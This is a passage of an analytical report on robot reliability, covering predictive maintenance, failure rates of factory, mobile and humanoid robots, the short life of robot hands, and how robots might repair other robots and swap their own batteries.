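### Predictive maintenance

Many factories now try to catch failures before they happen. By April 2017, General Motors (GM) had connected 7,500 of its 30,000 factory robots to the internet, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Cuts Down Time with 7,500 Connected Robots* (2017). GM had used data from these robots to avoid about 100 potential failures in two years. Advance warning was useful because replacing a robot could take up to eight hours. It also let GM order parts when a robot began to show wear, instead of storing them at the plant.

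FANUC offers a similar service, *ZDT (Zero Down Time)*, that looks for abnormal behavior in reducers and motors. The company reports more than 35,000 connected robots and more than 2,000 prevented stoppages as of December 2025.

GM's figures don't give a failure rate. If its 7,500 robots had each worked 3,840 hours a year for two years, they would have run for 57.6 million hours, or 576,000 hours per averted failure. That is nearly six times the highest MTBF that any maker claims. If the true MTBF were 50,000 hours, the robots would have had about 1,150 failures in that time, and the monitoring would have caught fewer than one in ten. The actual share is unknown, because GM didn't report how many failures it didn't avoid and probably connected the robots gradually.

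Averted failures are also hard to verify. When a technician replaces a noisy gearbox, nobody finds out whether it would have failed the next week or run for another three years. Some of the 2,000 stoppages counted as averted might not have happened anyway. FANUC's total also has no starting date, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate.

For a fleet without people, predictive maintenance reduces downtime but not the number of parts used. A robot with a failing gearbox still needs a new one, and gets it a little earlier than it otherwise would. A system that replaces parts at the first sign of trouble could even use up the spares faster.

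Faults in a robot joint are hard to detect. According to Plant Services, the usual methods of vibration analysis don't work because joints move slowly and rarely make a full turn, and the joint housings carry away the heat that a thermal camera would detect. Motor current and temperature often change only once the damage is advanced.

An alternative is to track the arm's position. Starr and colleagues pointed a video camera at an edge on a robot and measured how far the edge strayed each time the robot returned to the same position. They tested the system on gantry robots about 15 years old, with a recommended tolerance of 0.35 millimeters. On one of them, the error rose from 2 to 3 millimeters during an afternoon, then jumped to nearly 10, and the robot failed. The measurement gave only a few hours' warning, but it needed no contact with the robot, and any machine with a good camera could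 make it.

Newer methods detect unusual patterns in the forces on each joint. Working with the carmaker Renault, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (*Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, 2026) recorded the difference between the torque that a joint's controller commanded and the torque that it measured. Their method plots three successive readings as a point in a cube divided into a million cells. It records which cells the points fall into during a healthy period, then calculates what share of the latest 5,000 points fall into cells that were empty during that period. A rising share suggests that the joint's behavior is changing, probably because of wear.

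Renault has about 5,000 robots, but the study used data from only 21 of them, covering up to three years each. Five of the 21 had confirmed mechanical failures. The indicator generally rose as those five approached failure and did better than several neural networks, but five failures are too few to set a dependable alarm level. The fleet's failure rate also can't be estimated from this sample, because the 21 robots were a selected group.

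The method's record of healthy behavior also becomes useless when engineers give the robot a new task, because its joints then produce new patterns. This weakness matters more outside a car plant. A welding robot may keep the same task for years, whereas a robot that maintains a data center could change tasks every few minutes.

Robot makers probably know much more about failures than they publish. ABB says in *Boosting robot uptime and efficiency by preventing unexpected failures* that it compares its customers' robots with more than two decades of data from thousands of machines. A table of the failures in that data, by age and part, would be more informative than an advertised MTBF.

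### Robots that move about

Mobile robots have a much worse record, though most of the published data are old. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots for two years and found an MTBF of 8 hours and an availability below 50%. In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) used three years of data on 15 robots and found an MTBF of 24 hours and an availability of 54%, which by the availability formula means that the average failure took a robot out of service for about 20 hours. They warned that the times varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures.

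*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of early unmanned ground vehicles in military tests and in search and rescue, including the response at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures (MTBF) was between 6 and 20 hours. Grippers and other parts that act on the surroundings accounted for half of the failures in one study, and the control system accounted for 54% in another. Makers had designed many of the robots for a narrow range of conditions, and their radio links often could not reach far enough.

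In two of the studies reviewed in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. But in another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody made the repair.

Over a later 34-month period, the time between failures of one mobile robot system ranged from 5 to 2,128 hours. The encoder and the tires caused 73.8% of the failures. Tires are consumables, which another robot might replace fairly easily. The battery was the most reliable component even though its working life is short, since a battery that has slowly lost a fifth of its capacity may never appear in a failure log.

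In 2015, Wienke and Wrede asked robotics researchers how long their laboratory robots ran between failures, and received 61 complete responses (*Results of the Survey*, 2017). The answers formed two clusters, one from minutes to a few hours and the other from days to weeks. The longer times may have come from systems that were closer to finished products, or from respondents who counted idle time by mistake. Respondents reported hardware as the most frequent cause of failure, but the survey relied on their recollections rather than on logs.

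Warehouse operators have far larger mobile fleets, but they publish little about how often the machines fail. The most relevant recent figures come from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes 96 robots that practiced object-handling jobs such as packaging phones while sharing what they learned. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for a single robot. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, a little under half an hour per fault.

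Many of those faults probably didn't involve broken hardware, since the control system was built to restart a robot's software after a failure while the others kept working. People were also present to reset the objects after each attempt. At that rate, the run's 30 incidents would have taken about 11 hours, which is much too short to show wear. The run does show how often a modern robot doing fiddly work may need attention, even when nothing has worn out.

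### Which figures apply to upkeep robots

A robot that replaces servers has the same kinds of motors, reducers and cables in its arm as a factory robot. For those parts, the users' figures of roughly 5,000 to 30,000 hours are a better starting point than the makers' claims. The arm may fail less often than a paint robot's if it is idle for much of the day between server failures. Collisions may make it fail more often, because a factory arm repeats a path that engineers have already cleared of obstacles.

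The cell data apply only partly to upkeep robots, which have no clamps, conveyors or welding water. They do have grippers and cameras, and *The Review of Reliability Factors* lists grippers, tools, sensors and wiring as the least reliable parts of a robot system. Positional failures are likely to be more common than in a factory, because a robot on wheels has to find its position again at every rack, while a welding arm is bolted to the floor.

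The old field data for mobile robots overstate how often they would fail in a data center. The robots of 2003 often drove over rubble, while a data center has flat floors, steady light and good wireless coverage. Robots that maintain power lines and outdoor equipment work in conditions closer to those of 2003, so the same robot could fail at quite different rates outdoors and in a data center.

Suppose an upkeep robot's arm has an MTBF of 20,000 hours, its wheeled base 2,000, and its gripper and cameras together 1,000. These values are assumed, since nobody has published measurements for such a robot. Adding the parts' failure rates gives the whole machine an MTBF of 645 hours. Doubling the arm's MTBF would raise that to only 656 hours, while doubling that of the gripper and cameras would raise it to 952, so an engineer who wanted a more reliable robot would do better to start with the gripper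 and cameras.

Minor stops come on top of that. Judging by the 96 learning robots, a maintenance robot might need a restart or other help every day or two, and a new part every few weeks or months. A restart needs no spare parts, but someone or something has to do it, and a robot with its gripper stuck in a rack may not be able to free itself.

Predictive maintenance could carry over too if each robot performed the same short set of test movements every day, because varied work gives a monitoring system no stable pattern to compare against. The consultants in Plant Services got repeatable readings in a similar way, by running robots through a special diagnostic program. The daily test would take a few minutes of working time, and a second robot could use its camera to check whether the arm still reached the right place.

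## How long humanoid robots and robot hands last

A welding arm does one job in one place, so a factory can bolt it to the floor and arrange everything else around it. Upkeep jobs are scattered across sites laid out for people. In one shift, a robot might replace a server, clean an air filter in another hall and tighten a fitting on a pump outdoors. In Koetsier's *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), Arnaud Robert, president of the humanoid maker Hexagon Robotics, agrees that ordinary automation is better for a task in a fixed spot. He sees a use for humanoids where a robot has to move around as well as handle things, or switch jobs as demand shifts within the factory. Hexagon's own humanoid has wheels instead of legs, which would suit the flat floors of a data center too.

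Humanoid robots have more parts to wear out than a fixed arm. A humanoid with two 20-joint hands has at least 60 joints, ten times as many as most factory arms. Cables pass through many of these joints. Legs take an impact at every step, and a legged robot that loses power may fall over, while a fixed arm only sags a little.

In a treadmill test in October 2026, a Figure 03, the current humanoid from the American company Figure, took 1.2 million steps in nine days, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). Each leg landed about 600,000 times. At that pace, the cables in a leg would take 18 days to bend 1.2 million times, the number of movements FANUC allows for the cable conduit in its robots' wrists. If each landing counted as one of the 10,000 bends a strain wave gear is allowed under impact, the gear would reach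 its limit in under four hours. Designers of legged robots have to keep the shock of walking well below the level of such an impact or choose a tougher reducer. The legs of Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility, have cycloidal actuators, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). In a cycloidal reducer, a lobed disc rolls around inside a ring of pins, and many lobes share the load.

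Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges its battery in nine, so it could go through 14 or 15 charges a day. At that rate, a pack that lasts 1,000 full cycles would wear out in about ten weeks, and one that lasts 2,000 in less than five months. Agility may well use cells with a longer cycle life, since ordinary ones don't tolerate nine-minute charging.

### The record from factories and warehouses

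Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the most detailed published account of humanoids at work in a factory. It describes an 11-month deployment of Figure 02, the company's previous model, in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots placed sheet-metal parts on welding fixtures in ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is about six months of weekdays, so part of the 11 months probably went to testing. Figure doesn't say how many robots shared those hours.

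The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. It had to fit three joints, moving cables and a circuit board into a tight space that was hard to cool. The board passed signals between the main computer and the wrist actuators. For Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count. Three failures in 1,250 hours would mean a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 417 hours, or one repair every eight weeks on the BMW schedule. Ten failures would mean an MTBF of 125 hours, or one repair every two and a half weeks. Either rate might seem minimal for a new product.

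Figure 02 won't provide much data on long-term wear either, because the robots apparently became obsolete before they wore out. In September 2026, Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced that most of the fleet was gone, after the company had trained robots to jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. Maintaining them "no longer makes sense" as the Figure 03 fleet grows, and disassembling each one would have taken enough staff time to delay the next model.

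Agility reports a much larger total of more than 65,000 operating hours for all its Digit robots. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* gave that figure in June 2026, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* gave the same figure in November. Twenty robots working ten-hour weekday shifts would have added about 20,000 hours in between, so either Agility is repeating an old figure or very few of its robots are working.

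Some evidence supports the second explanation. Agility refers to nine customer facilities, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that these are commitments, customers have confirmed only one deployment, and the flagship customer has three robots. The article also cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the hand maker LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are actually working. Buyers got most of the others for entertainment.

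Digit's workload during those hours may also have been light. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, it moves plastic crates called totes from mobile robots to conveyors. It took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes, which 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates as roughly 196 a day. The article notes that a person might move that many in a single shift.

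Agility assumes that each robot will last five years. At 20 hours a day, which the company says Digit 5 can manage, that is 36,500 hours, so the whole fleet's recorded hours add up to less than two such lifetimes. Sankar (2026), an investor, doubts the five-year assumption in *Agility Robotics*. In 2025, Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots at customers' sites. Sankar takes this as a sign that older robots left service before five years, though the filing doesn't identify which equipment lost value.

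According to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, the Chinese company AGIBOT ran its G2 robot on a consumer electronics line at Longcheer Technology for 140 hours (less than six days) without a break, with a success rate of 99.9%. Before the run, AGIBOT had found and fixed dozens of software, hardware and communications problems at the plant.

### Endurance trials in autumn 2026

Figure's treadmill walk was meant to push the robot until something broke, and it lasted 216 hours, longer than the AGIBOT run. Schock (2026) reports in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* that the robot was still walking when Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, posted the result. A robot with an MTBF of 72 hours would have about a 5% chance of walking for 216 hours without a failure (exp(−216/72) ≈ 0.05). The test therefore makes an MTBF below about 72 hours unlikely, but it can't distinguish 500 hours from 50,000.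 It also left out much of what wears a working robot, because a cable supplied the power and the hands were idle.

*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) relays the results of tests in which two Chinese companies put their robots to work on real jobs in November. AGIBOT ran six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They handled 1,730 tasks between them, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around, and one couldn't stock shelves. Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts for an eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions, but it declined to say how many parts they sorted.

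### Hardware failures and task failures

The robot that left the shop failed at its task, but no one reported a problem with its motors, and no spare part would have helped. Digit's accuracy of about 98% at the GXO warehouse also measures task performance. It implies about four failed moves a day, any of which could have been caused by a bad grip, a badly placed tote or a worn joint.

In a fleet without people, task failures mostly waste time, while hardware failures use up parts. In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), two Agility engineers rank quick repair above preventing failures. This makes sense for software and unreliable Wi-Fi, which their talk is mainly about. Halving the mean time to repair raises availability exactly as much as doubling the mean time between failures. But repairing broken wrists twice as fast doesn't reduce the number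 of replacement wrists the fleet needs.

Companies rarely publish enough to separate the two kinds of failure. Figure wanted its robots to place all three parts of a load correctly more than 99% of the time, and to get through a shift without a person pausing or resetting them. It tracked both measures but published only the targets, not the results. IIoT World nevertheless lists accuracy above 99% as "verified output". Tesla may have 1,000 or more Optimus robots in its own factories, but it has released no uptime, throughput or error rates. Agility reports total hours but not how many failures occurred.

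A useful record would list each robot's hours, its failures by part, the number of times a person stepped in, and the spare parts it used. Neely suggests buyers ask the maker for a log of every stop. Such logs probably exist, because Figure describes logging every intervention at BMW.

### How long hands last

The public evidence on hands is more specific, partly because robot companies buy many of them from suppliers and complain when they break. Dong Qinpeng, who leads the development of humanoid-type robots at the warehouse automation company Geek+, gave the most useful figures to the Chinese business outlet Yicai for *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026). A warehouse robot grips something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grips. The worst and best cases are:

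300,000 / 10,000 = 30 days

500,000 / 8,000 = 62.5 days

So the simpler hands Dong was talking about, which have few independently driven joints, last one to two months. If a robot shares the work between two hands, each one lasts longer, but the robot wears out just as many per year. A fleet of 100 such robots would use up roughly 580 to 1,220 hands a year, and would empty a storeroom of 240 spares in two and a half to five months.

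By this measure, the BMW deployment was a light test. If each part took one grip, its 90,000 parts required as many grips as 9 to 11 days of work in a Geek+ warehouse.

A maintenance robot would probably grip things far less often than a warehouse robot. If it made ten repairs a day and each took 50 grips, the same hands would last 600 to 1,000 days. But a server can weigh far more than most warehouse goods, and hand makers rarely give the load along with the number of cycles.

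In the same Yicai report, a robot company manager identified by the pseudonym Wang Hao said that hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after lifting 5-kilogram objects about 50 times. Wang was fairly forgiving because the hands cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) a pair, but thought an industrial hand should survive at least 10,000 uses. At the rate Dong describes, a robot would reach 10,000 uses in little more than a day.

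Inspire called the case an outlier. It said it had shipped more than 10,000 hands to about 700 customers in the previous year, and that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. Both accounts can be true, because a million cycles is the best result rather than the average, and Wang's company is one customer out of hundreds. The article doesn't mention how many of the company's hands broke.

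Ordinary wear probably can't explain the 20,000-fold gap between 50 and a million. If a hand's life fell with the cube of its load, as a ball bearing's does, Wang's robots would have had to load the hands about 27 times as heavily as Inspire's test did. It seems more likely that a part snapped because of a manufacturing defect or a load the hand was never strong enough to take. Inspire has since replaced hard plastic with metal in some models, after finding that hands on working robots need a stiffer structure than those in research laboratories.

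### Dexterity against durability

A human hand has more than 20 independent movements, which engineers call degrees of freedom, and a robot hand generally needs one motor for each. There are three main ways to drive the fingers, which 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) compares using interviews with people in the industry:

| Drive | How it works | Main drawback | Price per hand | Working life |
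|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Motors in the palm push rigid rods | Room for only a few motors | $3,000–7,400 | Two to three months |
| Tendon | Motors in the arm pull cords | Cords stretch and go slack | $15,000 or more | Makers rarely claim over a month |
| Direct drive | Motors sit in the fingers | Heat, bulk and weight | $15,000 or more | Makers rarely claim over a month |

Tesla chose tendons and built a hand with 25 degrees of freedom. According to the same article, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, the hand lasted six weeks in training for parcel sorting and cost more than $6,000. Replacing two such hands every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year. LatePost estimates slightly less, nearly $100,000 a year, for all of a working robot's replacement parts, perhaps because the robot doesn't work every week. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing a Digit,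 including software.

The hand and forearm also held up production of Optimus. According to 钛媒体's *谁在卡灵巧手的脖子？*, Tesla paused some of its production lines in 2025 and was left with a stock of unfinished robots without hands. Figure's trouble at BMW was also in the forearm. The hand and forearm contain many of a humanoid's smallest motors and cables, and they bump into things more than most other parts.

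Adding joints shortens a hand's life even if each joint is as reliable as before. If every joint has the same constant failure rate and the hand needs all of them, a hand with 20 joints will fail 3.3 times as often as one with six. In practice the difference is larger, because the designer has to make each of the 20 joints smaller. Hand makers told 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, that extra degrees of freedom can raise the failure rate and lower the success rate at tasks when the control software can't handle them. One maker thought a hand needs at least 12 degrees of freedom, and preferably about 20, to hold and turn any object.

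Many companies that show five-fingered hands at trade fairs use two-fingered grippers for simple jobs. Dong worries little about how long a two-fingered gripper will last, but it can't pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks a million different products. Geek+ chose three fingers, which can hold more shapes than two and leave more room than five for sturdy motors and well-routed cables.

A data center is easier than a warehouse in this respect because it has far fewer kinds of objects, and its owner can choose servers with handles that suit a simple gripper, as SoftBank did with its cableless rack. Digit 5 has a standard mounting flange for changing tools quickly, so one robot could use a sturdy gripper for servers and a more delicate hand for cables. Repairing other robots is harder to simplify because their screws and connectors are small and mostly positioned for human fingers.

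### Young products or lasting limits

Hands and humanoids may simply be at an early stage. The life of linkage hands has grown four- to sixfold in a year, from only half a month. AGIBOT started choosing suppliers for some of the G2's main parts only in early 2025, and at first could hardly find any that met its standards. Chinese makers sold just 19,200 dexterous hands in 2025 and assembled most of them manually, so they have had little chance to find and remove common faults. The first industrial robots broke down often too, and the next generation ran far longer between failures. Honda's durability tests also suggest that hands with many joints can last. Its *Multi-Fingered Hand* has 16 driven joints and has completed more than 450,000 test cycles, about as many as Dong expects from much simpler hands, although Honda doesn't state the load.

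The main reason to think robot hands will remain less durable is their size. At the same stress, a gear half as large can carry only about an eighth of the torque, so small joints have less margin for a hard knock. A bigger gear would solve that but make the hand heavier and slower. Human hands are no stronger than they need to be, and last for decades because living tissue repairs itself. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, has warned investors in humanoid start-ups that they are wasting their money. Caixin's *The Misguided Quest for a Human-Like Robot Hand* (2025) discusses his warning and asks whether robots need hands as dexterous as ours.

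A hand in a Geek+ warehouse would have to survive 15 to 18 million grips to last the five years that Agility assumes for a whole robot. That is about 30 to 60 times as many as hands survive today. Two more improvements like last year's would bring linkage hands close to that, but the first improvements tend to be the easiest, and the gain from replacing plastic with metal can't be repeated. Hands with few joints seem to be short-lived mostly because the technology is new, while those with 20 or more will probably still fall somewhat short of five years as it matures, because they lack space.

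Some makers are compensating for the short life of their hands by making parts easier to replace. Zhongke Huisi, a Chinese start-up, says that a technician can change the tendons of its forthcoming hand in three minutes at almost no cost (杨, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*). The fingers of the direct-drive hand in *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2* can be removed by undoing a few screws. Operators could then treat tendons and fingers as consumables and keep the rest of the hand for much longer, provided that another robot can do the three-minute tendon change.

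## The steps of a repair, and which of them robots can do

People still repair nearly all robots. In August 2026, a G1 humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell during a 400-meter heat at the World Humanoid Robot Games and damaged its head. Engineers from GMO, the Japanese internet group that had entered the robot, fitted spare parts within ten minutes, in time for the semifinal. According to IT之家's *机器人坏了也能叫救护车了* (2026), this gave GMO the idea for a "humanoid ambulance", which it announced the following month.

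The ambulance is a van that carries spare parts, computers and a stretcher for humanoids. It can also bring a replacement robot, according to Euronews' *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026). A human engineer travels with it, as Ghoshal reports in *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (2026). If the engineer can't fix a robot on site, GMO takes it to its laboratory in Tokyo.

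A GMO research engineer estimates that a humanoid has a 30% to 40% chance of a damaged part after three months of use. If that risk stayed constant, 76% to 87% of humanoids would have at least one damaged part within a year. GMO has a commercial interest in repairs, and a robot that runs races probably breaks more often than one that carries boxes.

Few operators publish how many technicians they employ per robot. GMO's laboratory will eventually have 100 humanoids and 100 engineers, according to The Nation's *GMO opens Tokyo humanoid robot lab to drive physical AI adoption*, but most of those engineers will presumably do work other than maintenance, since it is a development laboratory. Workers at robotaxi depots clean, charge and repair the cars. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), puts Amazon's warehouse fleet at more than a million robotic units,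 but we can't infer from that how many people maintain them.

The rest of this section follows one repair, the replacement of a failed elbow actuator, from the first sign of trouble to the final test.

### Finding the fault

Monitoring software can often detect a robot's failing elbow before anyone sees it. Diagnosis is harder, because many faults have similar symptoms. A technician reads the error codes, moves the joint by hand, listens to it, and may swap parts until the fault disappears. Replacing the whole actuator makes diagnosis easier, because the repairer only has to decide whether the fault is inside the actuator or outside it. One way to check is to remove the cover and plug a spare actuator into the same cable. If the spare turns normally, the cable is probably fine.

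In Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, Diego Galar, a professor who works on industrial maintenance, argues that robots can largely handle inspecting a plant, but people still have to interpret the data because most equipment doesn't expose its condition clearly. Interpretation is less of a problem when the broken equipment is a robot, since its joints already measure their own position and current. An AI model could compare those readings with the manufacturer's troubleshooting table. Diagnosis may therefore be one of the easier steps to automate, although each wrong diagnosis wastes several hours of work and perhaps a spare part.

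Lack of access to software can also hinder repairs. At Tokyo's Haneda airport, Unitree supplies the humanoids, GMO looks after them, and Japan Airlines uses them. Asia Times notes that GMO's business depends on solving ordinary problems locally without calling engineers in China, and that Unitree may keep tight control over the software tools. An AI system that maintained its own fleet would need those tools too, because without them a broken robot might not accept a working spare part.

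### Making the robot safe and moving it

Before opening the elbow, a technician switches off the power, waits for stored charge to drain away, and locks the switch so that nobody can turn the power back on. The forearm also needs support. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light factory arms, tells technicians in *Replacing Robot Arm Joints* to use lifting equipment and warns that an unsupported joint can fall as the screws come out. A repair robot could hold the forearm with one hand, but would then have only one left for the screws. A simple stand could hold the forearm instead, which would free both hands.

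A humanoid carries its own power supply, so making it safe to repair means taking out the battery. Some humanoids can now change their own batteries, but they do it standing at a station built for this. If a robot has collapsed onto its battery compartment, another robot has to roll it over first.

Moving a broken robot may be harder still. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its Atlas humanoid weighs 90 kilograms and can lift 50 kilograms briefly or 30 kilograms repeatedly. By those figures, two Atlases could lift a third onto a trolley, but carrying it any distance would take three. Once the broken robot is on wheels, moving it is easy. Amazon's Proteus, a driverless warehouse cart, moves loads of up to 400 kilograms, according to Rivière and Denain. A hoist might therefore help a fleet more than stronger humanoids would.

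A broken robot can often get to the workshop by itself. Rivière and Denain describe control software from the start-up Skild AI that adapts to jammed motors and even missing limbs while the robot is running. A humanoid with a failed elbow could probably still walk to the workshop, but one with a failed knee might have to hop or crawl, and a fall could damage it further. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so the repair robot has to go to it and work in the space available.

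### Opening the joint and unplugging the cables

Universal Robots' *e-Series Joint Replacement Manual* (2025) covers safety, lifting, tools and screw torques before disassembly. To disassemble the joint, the technician removes the cover and seals, unplugs the cables, and undoes either a clamp or a ring of screws.

To undo a screw, the repairer has to find it, seat the bit squarely in its head, notice if the bit slips, and keep the loose screw from dropping into the joint. Factory machines drive millions of screws, but the product arrives in the same position each time, while the screws on a broken robot could be at any angle. In the furniture-assembly experiment that Rivière and Denain considered closest to the full task, a robot positioned the planks and a person drove all the screws.

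Cables are awkward for a different reason. They bend when a robot pushes them, and their plugs often have small latches. Rivière and Denain collected results on several skills that an elbow repair would need:

| Skill | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting rigid connectors of four types, including USB and HDMI | 100% success | 27 seconds each |
| Inserting connectors on flexible cables into battery packs | 99% success at human speed, according to the battery maker CATL | Ports are easy to reach |
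| Threading laces through eyelets | 83% success | About five times slower than a person |
| Turning a key in a lock | About 52% average success across the developer's set of hard tasks | About five times slower than a person, and no evidence that it works on other locks |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% success | Operator can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot |

CATL's humanoids handle flexible cables on a working production line, which is the most encouraging result for robot repair. But working inside a robot's elbow is more like working inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the repairing robot's hand blocks its view. According to Rivière and Denain, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case as of February 2026.

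That was ten months ago, and forecasts in this field quickly become outdated. The key-turning task came from a set of challenges that a roboticist had designed to be beyond current machines. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he recalls expecting the task to require a sense of touch. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence did it using only cameras, after people had steered it through the task many times.

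### Fitting the new actuator

Putting a joint together takes more care than taking it apart. For its UR3 arm, Universal Robots tells technicians to clean the screws and coat them with an adhesive that keeps them from loosening. Technicians are then told to line up the marks on the two joints, push the joints gently together, and tighten the screws in a crosswise order so the connection closes evenly. They must also fit a new sealing ring every time, because the old one may no longer keep out dust and water.

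The larger screws on newer models need a torque of 2 newton-meters, give or take 15%. An electric screwdriver can control torque more consistently than a human hand. A robot is more likely to have trouble with the glue and the rubber ring, which it could pinch without detecting it.

*ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration of one robot repairing another, in which a pair of robot arms replaced a gripper finger. People performed the replacement 5,247 times by remote control, and a neural network learned to imitate their movements using four camera views. The arms had to pull the old finger out of a slot, pick up a new one, turn it the right way round, and push it in with millimeter accuracy. They succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, each limited to 80 seconds. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

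The arms were cheap and imprecise and had no force sensors, so they compensated by using their cameras. When the view of the slot was poor, the idle arm moved its wrist camera for a better one, a behavior learned from the human operators. The arms could also retry a failed insertion, but they often got stuck if the new finger started upside down, because the training data contained few such cases. New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* reports that the public video showed the whole replacement in one continuous shot with no human control.

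Replacing a finger is much easier than replacing an elbow, because the finger slides out of a slot, weighs little, and has no cables or seals. Nobody had to diagnose a fault or move a broken robot. In the same study, the success rate dropped as the work got longer. When the arms had three plastic gears to fit onto a socket, they fitted at least one in 95% of trials, at least two in 75%, and all three in 40%.

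An elbow repair has many more steps than that. Suppose eight screws hold the actuator at each end. The robot has to undo 16 screws and tighten 16, which makes 32 operations. If each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of getting through them all is

0.99³² ≈ 0.72

At 99.9% per screw, the chance of finishing rises to 97%. Retrying helps even more. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time per screw, detects each failure and can retry once has a 99.7% chance of finishing. Detecting a failure is therefore as valuable as avoiding it, as long as the first attempt does no lasting damage. A robot can pick up a dropped screw, but it can't retry after stripping a thread or bending a connector pin.

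Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at handling objects, according to Rivière and Denain. If a technician takes an hour to replace a robot arm's elbow, a robot might take three to ten. Even if the repair takes ten hours, an arm that fails every 5,000 hours would still be available 99.8% of the time, provided that the spare part is on the shelf.

Rivière and Denain consider weak transfer a bigger problem than speed. Most robots can perform a difficult task only with the objects and in the setting they trained on. A robot that had learned to replace a G1's elbow might fail on a G1's knee, and would very probably fail on the elbow of another maker's robot. Car plants avoid this problem by having robots repeat one task for years, but a repair workshop can't. A hundred identical robots can still break in dozens of ways, and some of those faults will be too rare to provide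 thousands of training examples.

General-purpose AI models may help with rare breakdowns. Anthropic tested them as supervisors of software that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Newer models were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Overall, the combination still did slightly worse than the arm's software alone, because the supervisor sometimes interfered with movements that would have worked. But the strongest models improved results on tasks that the software couldn't do alone, and a rare breakdown is more likely to be such a task.

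Galar proposes a stricter rule, that a maintenance task which is hard to do reliably by remote control will be impossible to automate safely. This makes sense for robots that learn by imitation, since they need good demonstrations. It seems too strong as a general rule, because factory machines place chips on circuit boards far faster than anyone could steer them. Still, it suggests a simple experiment in which an operator tries to replace an elbow by remote control. The steps that went wrong would show where the robot needs a better tool or the elbow needs a different design.

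### Testing the repair

Universal Robots requires technicians to test every new joint before using it, and warns of damage if they don't. The joint first moves slowly through its range while the controller checks its current and temperature. The brake then has to hold the forearm still with the power off. The robot also needs recalibration after the swap.

Most of this is software, and a robot can run it without human help. Today a person mainly checks for odd noises, a rubbing cable, or a seal that looks wrong. A second robot with a camera and microphone could check for these too, if it had learned what a good repair looks and sounds like. If the test fails, the repairer has to go back to the diagnosis and may have to open the joint again.

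### Battery exchange

Changing a battery is the upkeep job that humanoids have come closest to doing routinely by themselves. In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH announced that its Walker S2 could change its own battery in three minutes without shutting down or needing human help (Lin, 2025, *Meet Walker S2*). The robot carries two batteries, so it can run on one while it replaces the other.

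Robotics 24/7's *UBTECH Robotics’ Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities* describes a company video in which the robot walks to a charging station in a Shenzhen warehouse and swaps a battery pack. China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) mentions a standardized quick-change compartment and coordinated control of both arms. Because the compartment is standardized, the robot always handles the same battery in the same kind of slot and doesn't need the general skill that an elbow repair would demand.

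Boston Dynamics has since given Atlas a similar ability. According to Electronics For You's *humanoid robot swaps batteries autonomously to cut downtime*, Atlas detects when its battery is low, returns to its station, changes the pack in under three minutes and goes back to work.

UBTECH advertises the three-minute exchange but gives no success rate, which matters a great deal because exchanges are so frequent. A robot that runs for four hours on a battery pack and works around the clock needs about 2,200 exchanges a year. At 99% success, 22 of those would fail, and a fleet of 100 robots would have about six failures a day, some of which might leave a robot stranded with an empty battery. At 99.9%, the fleet would have about four failures a week.

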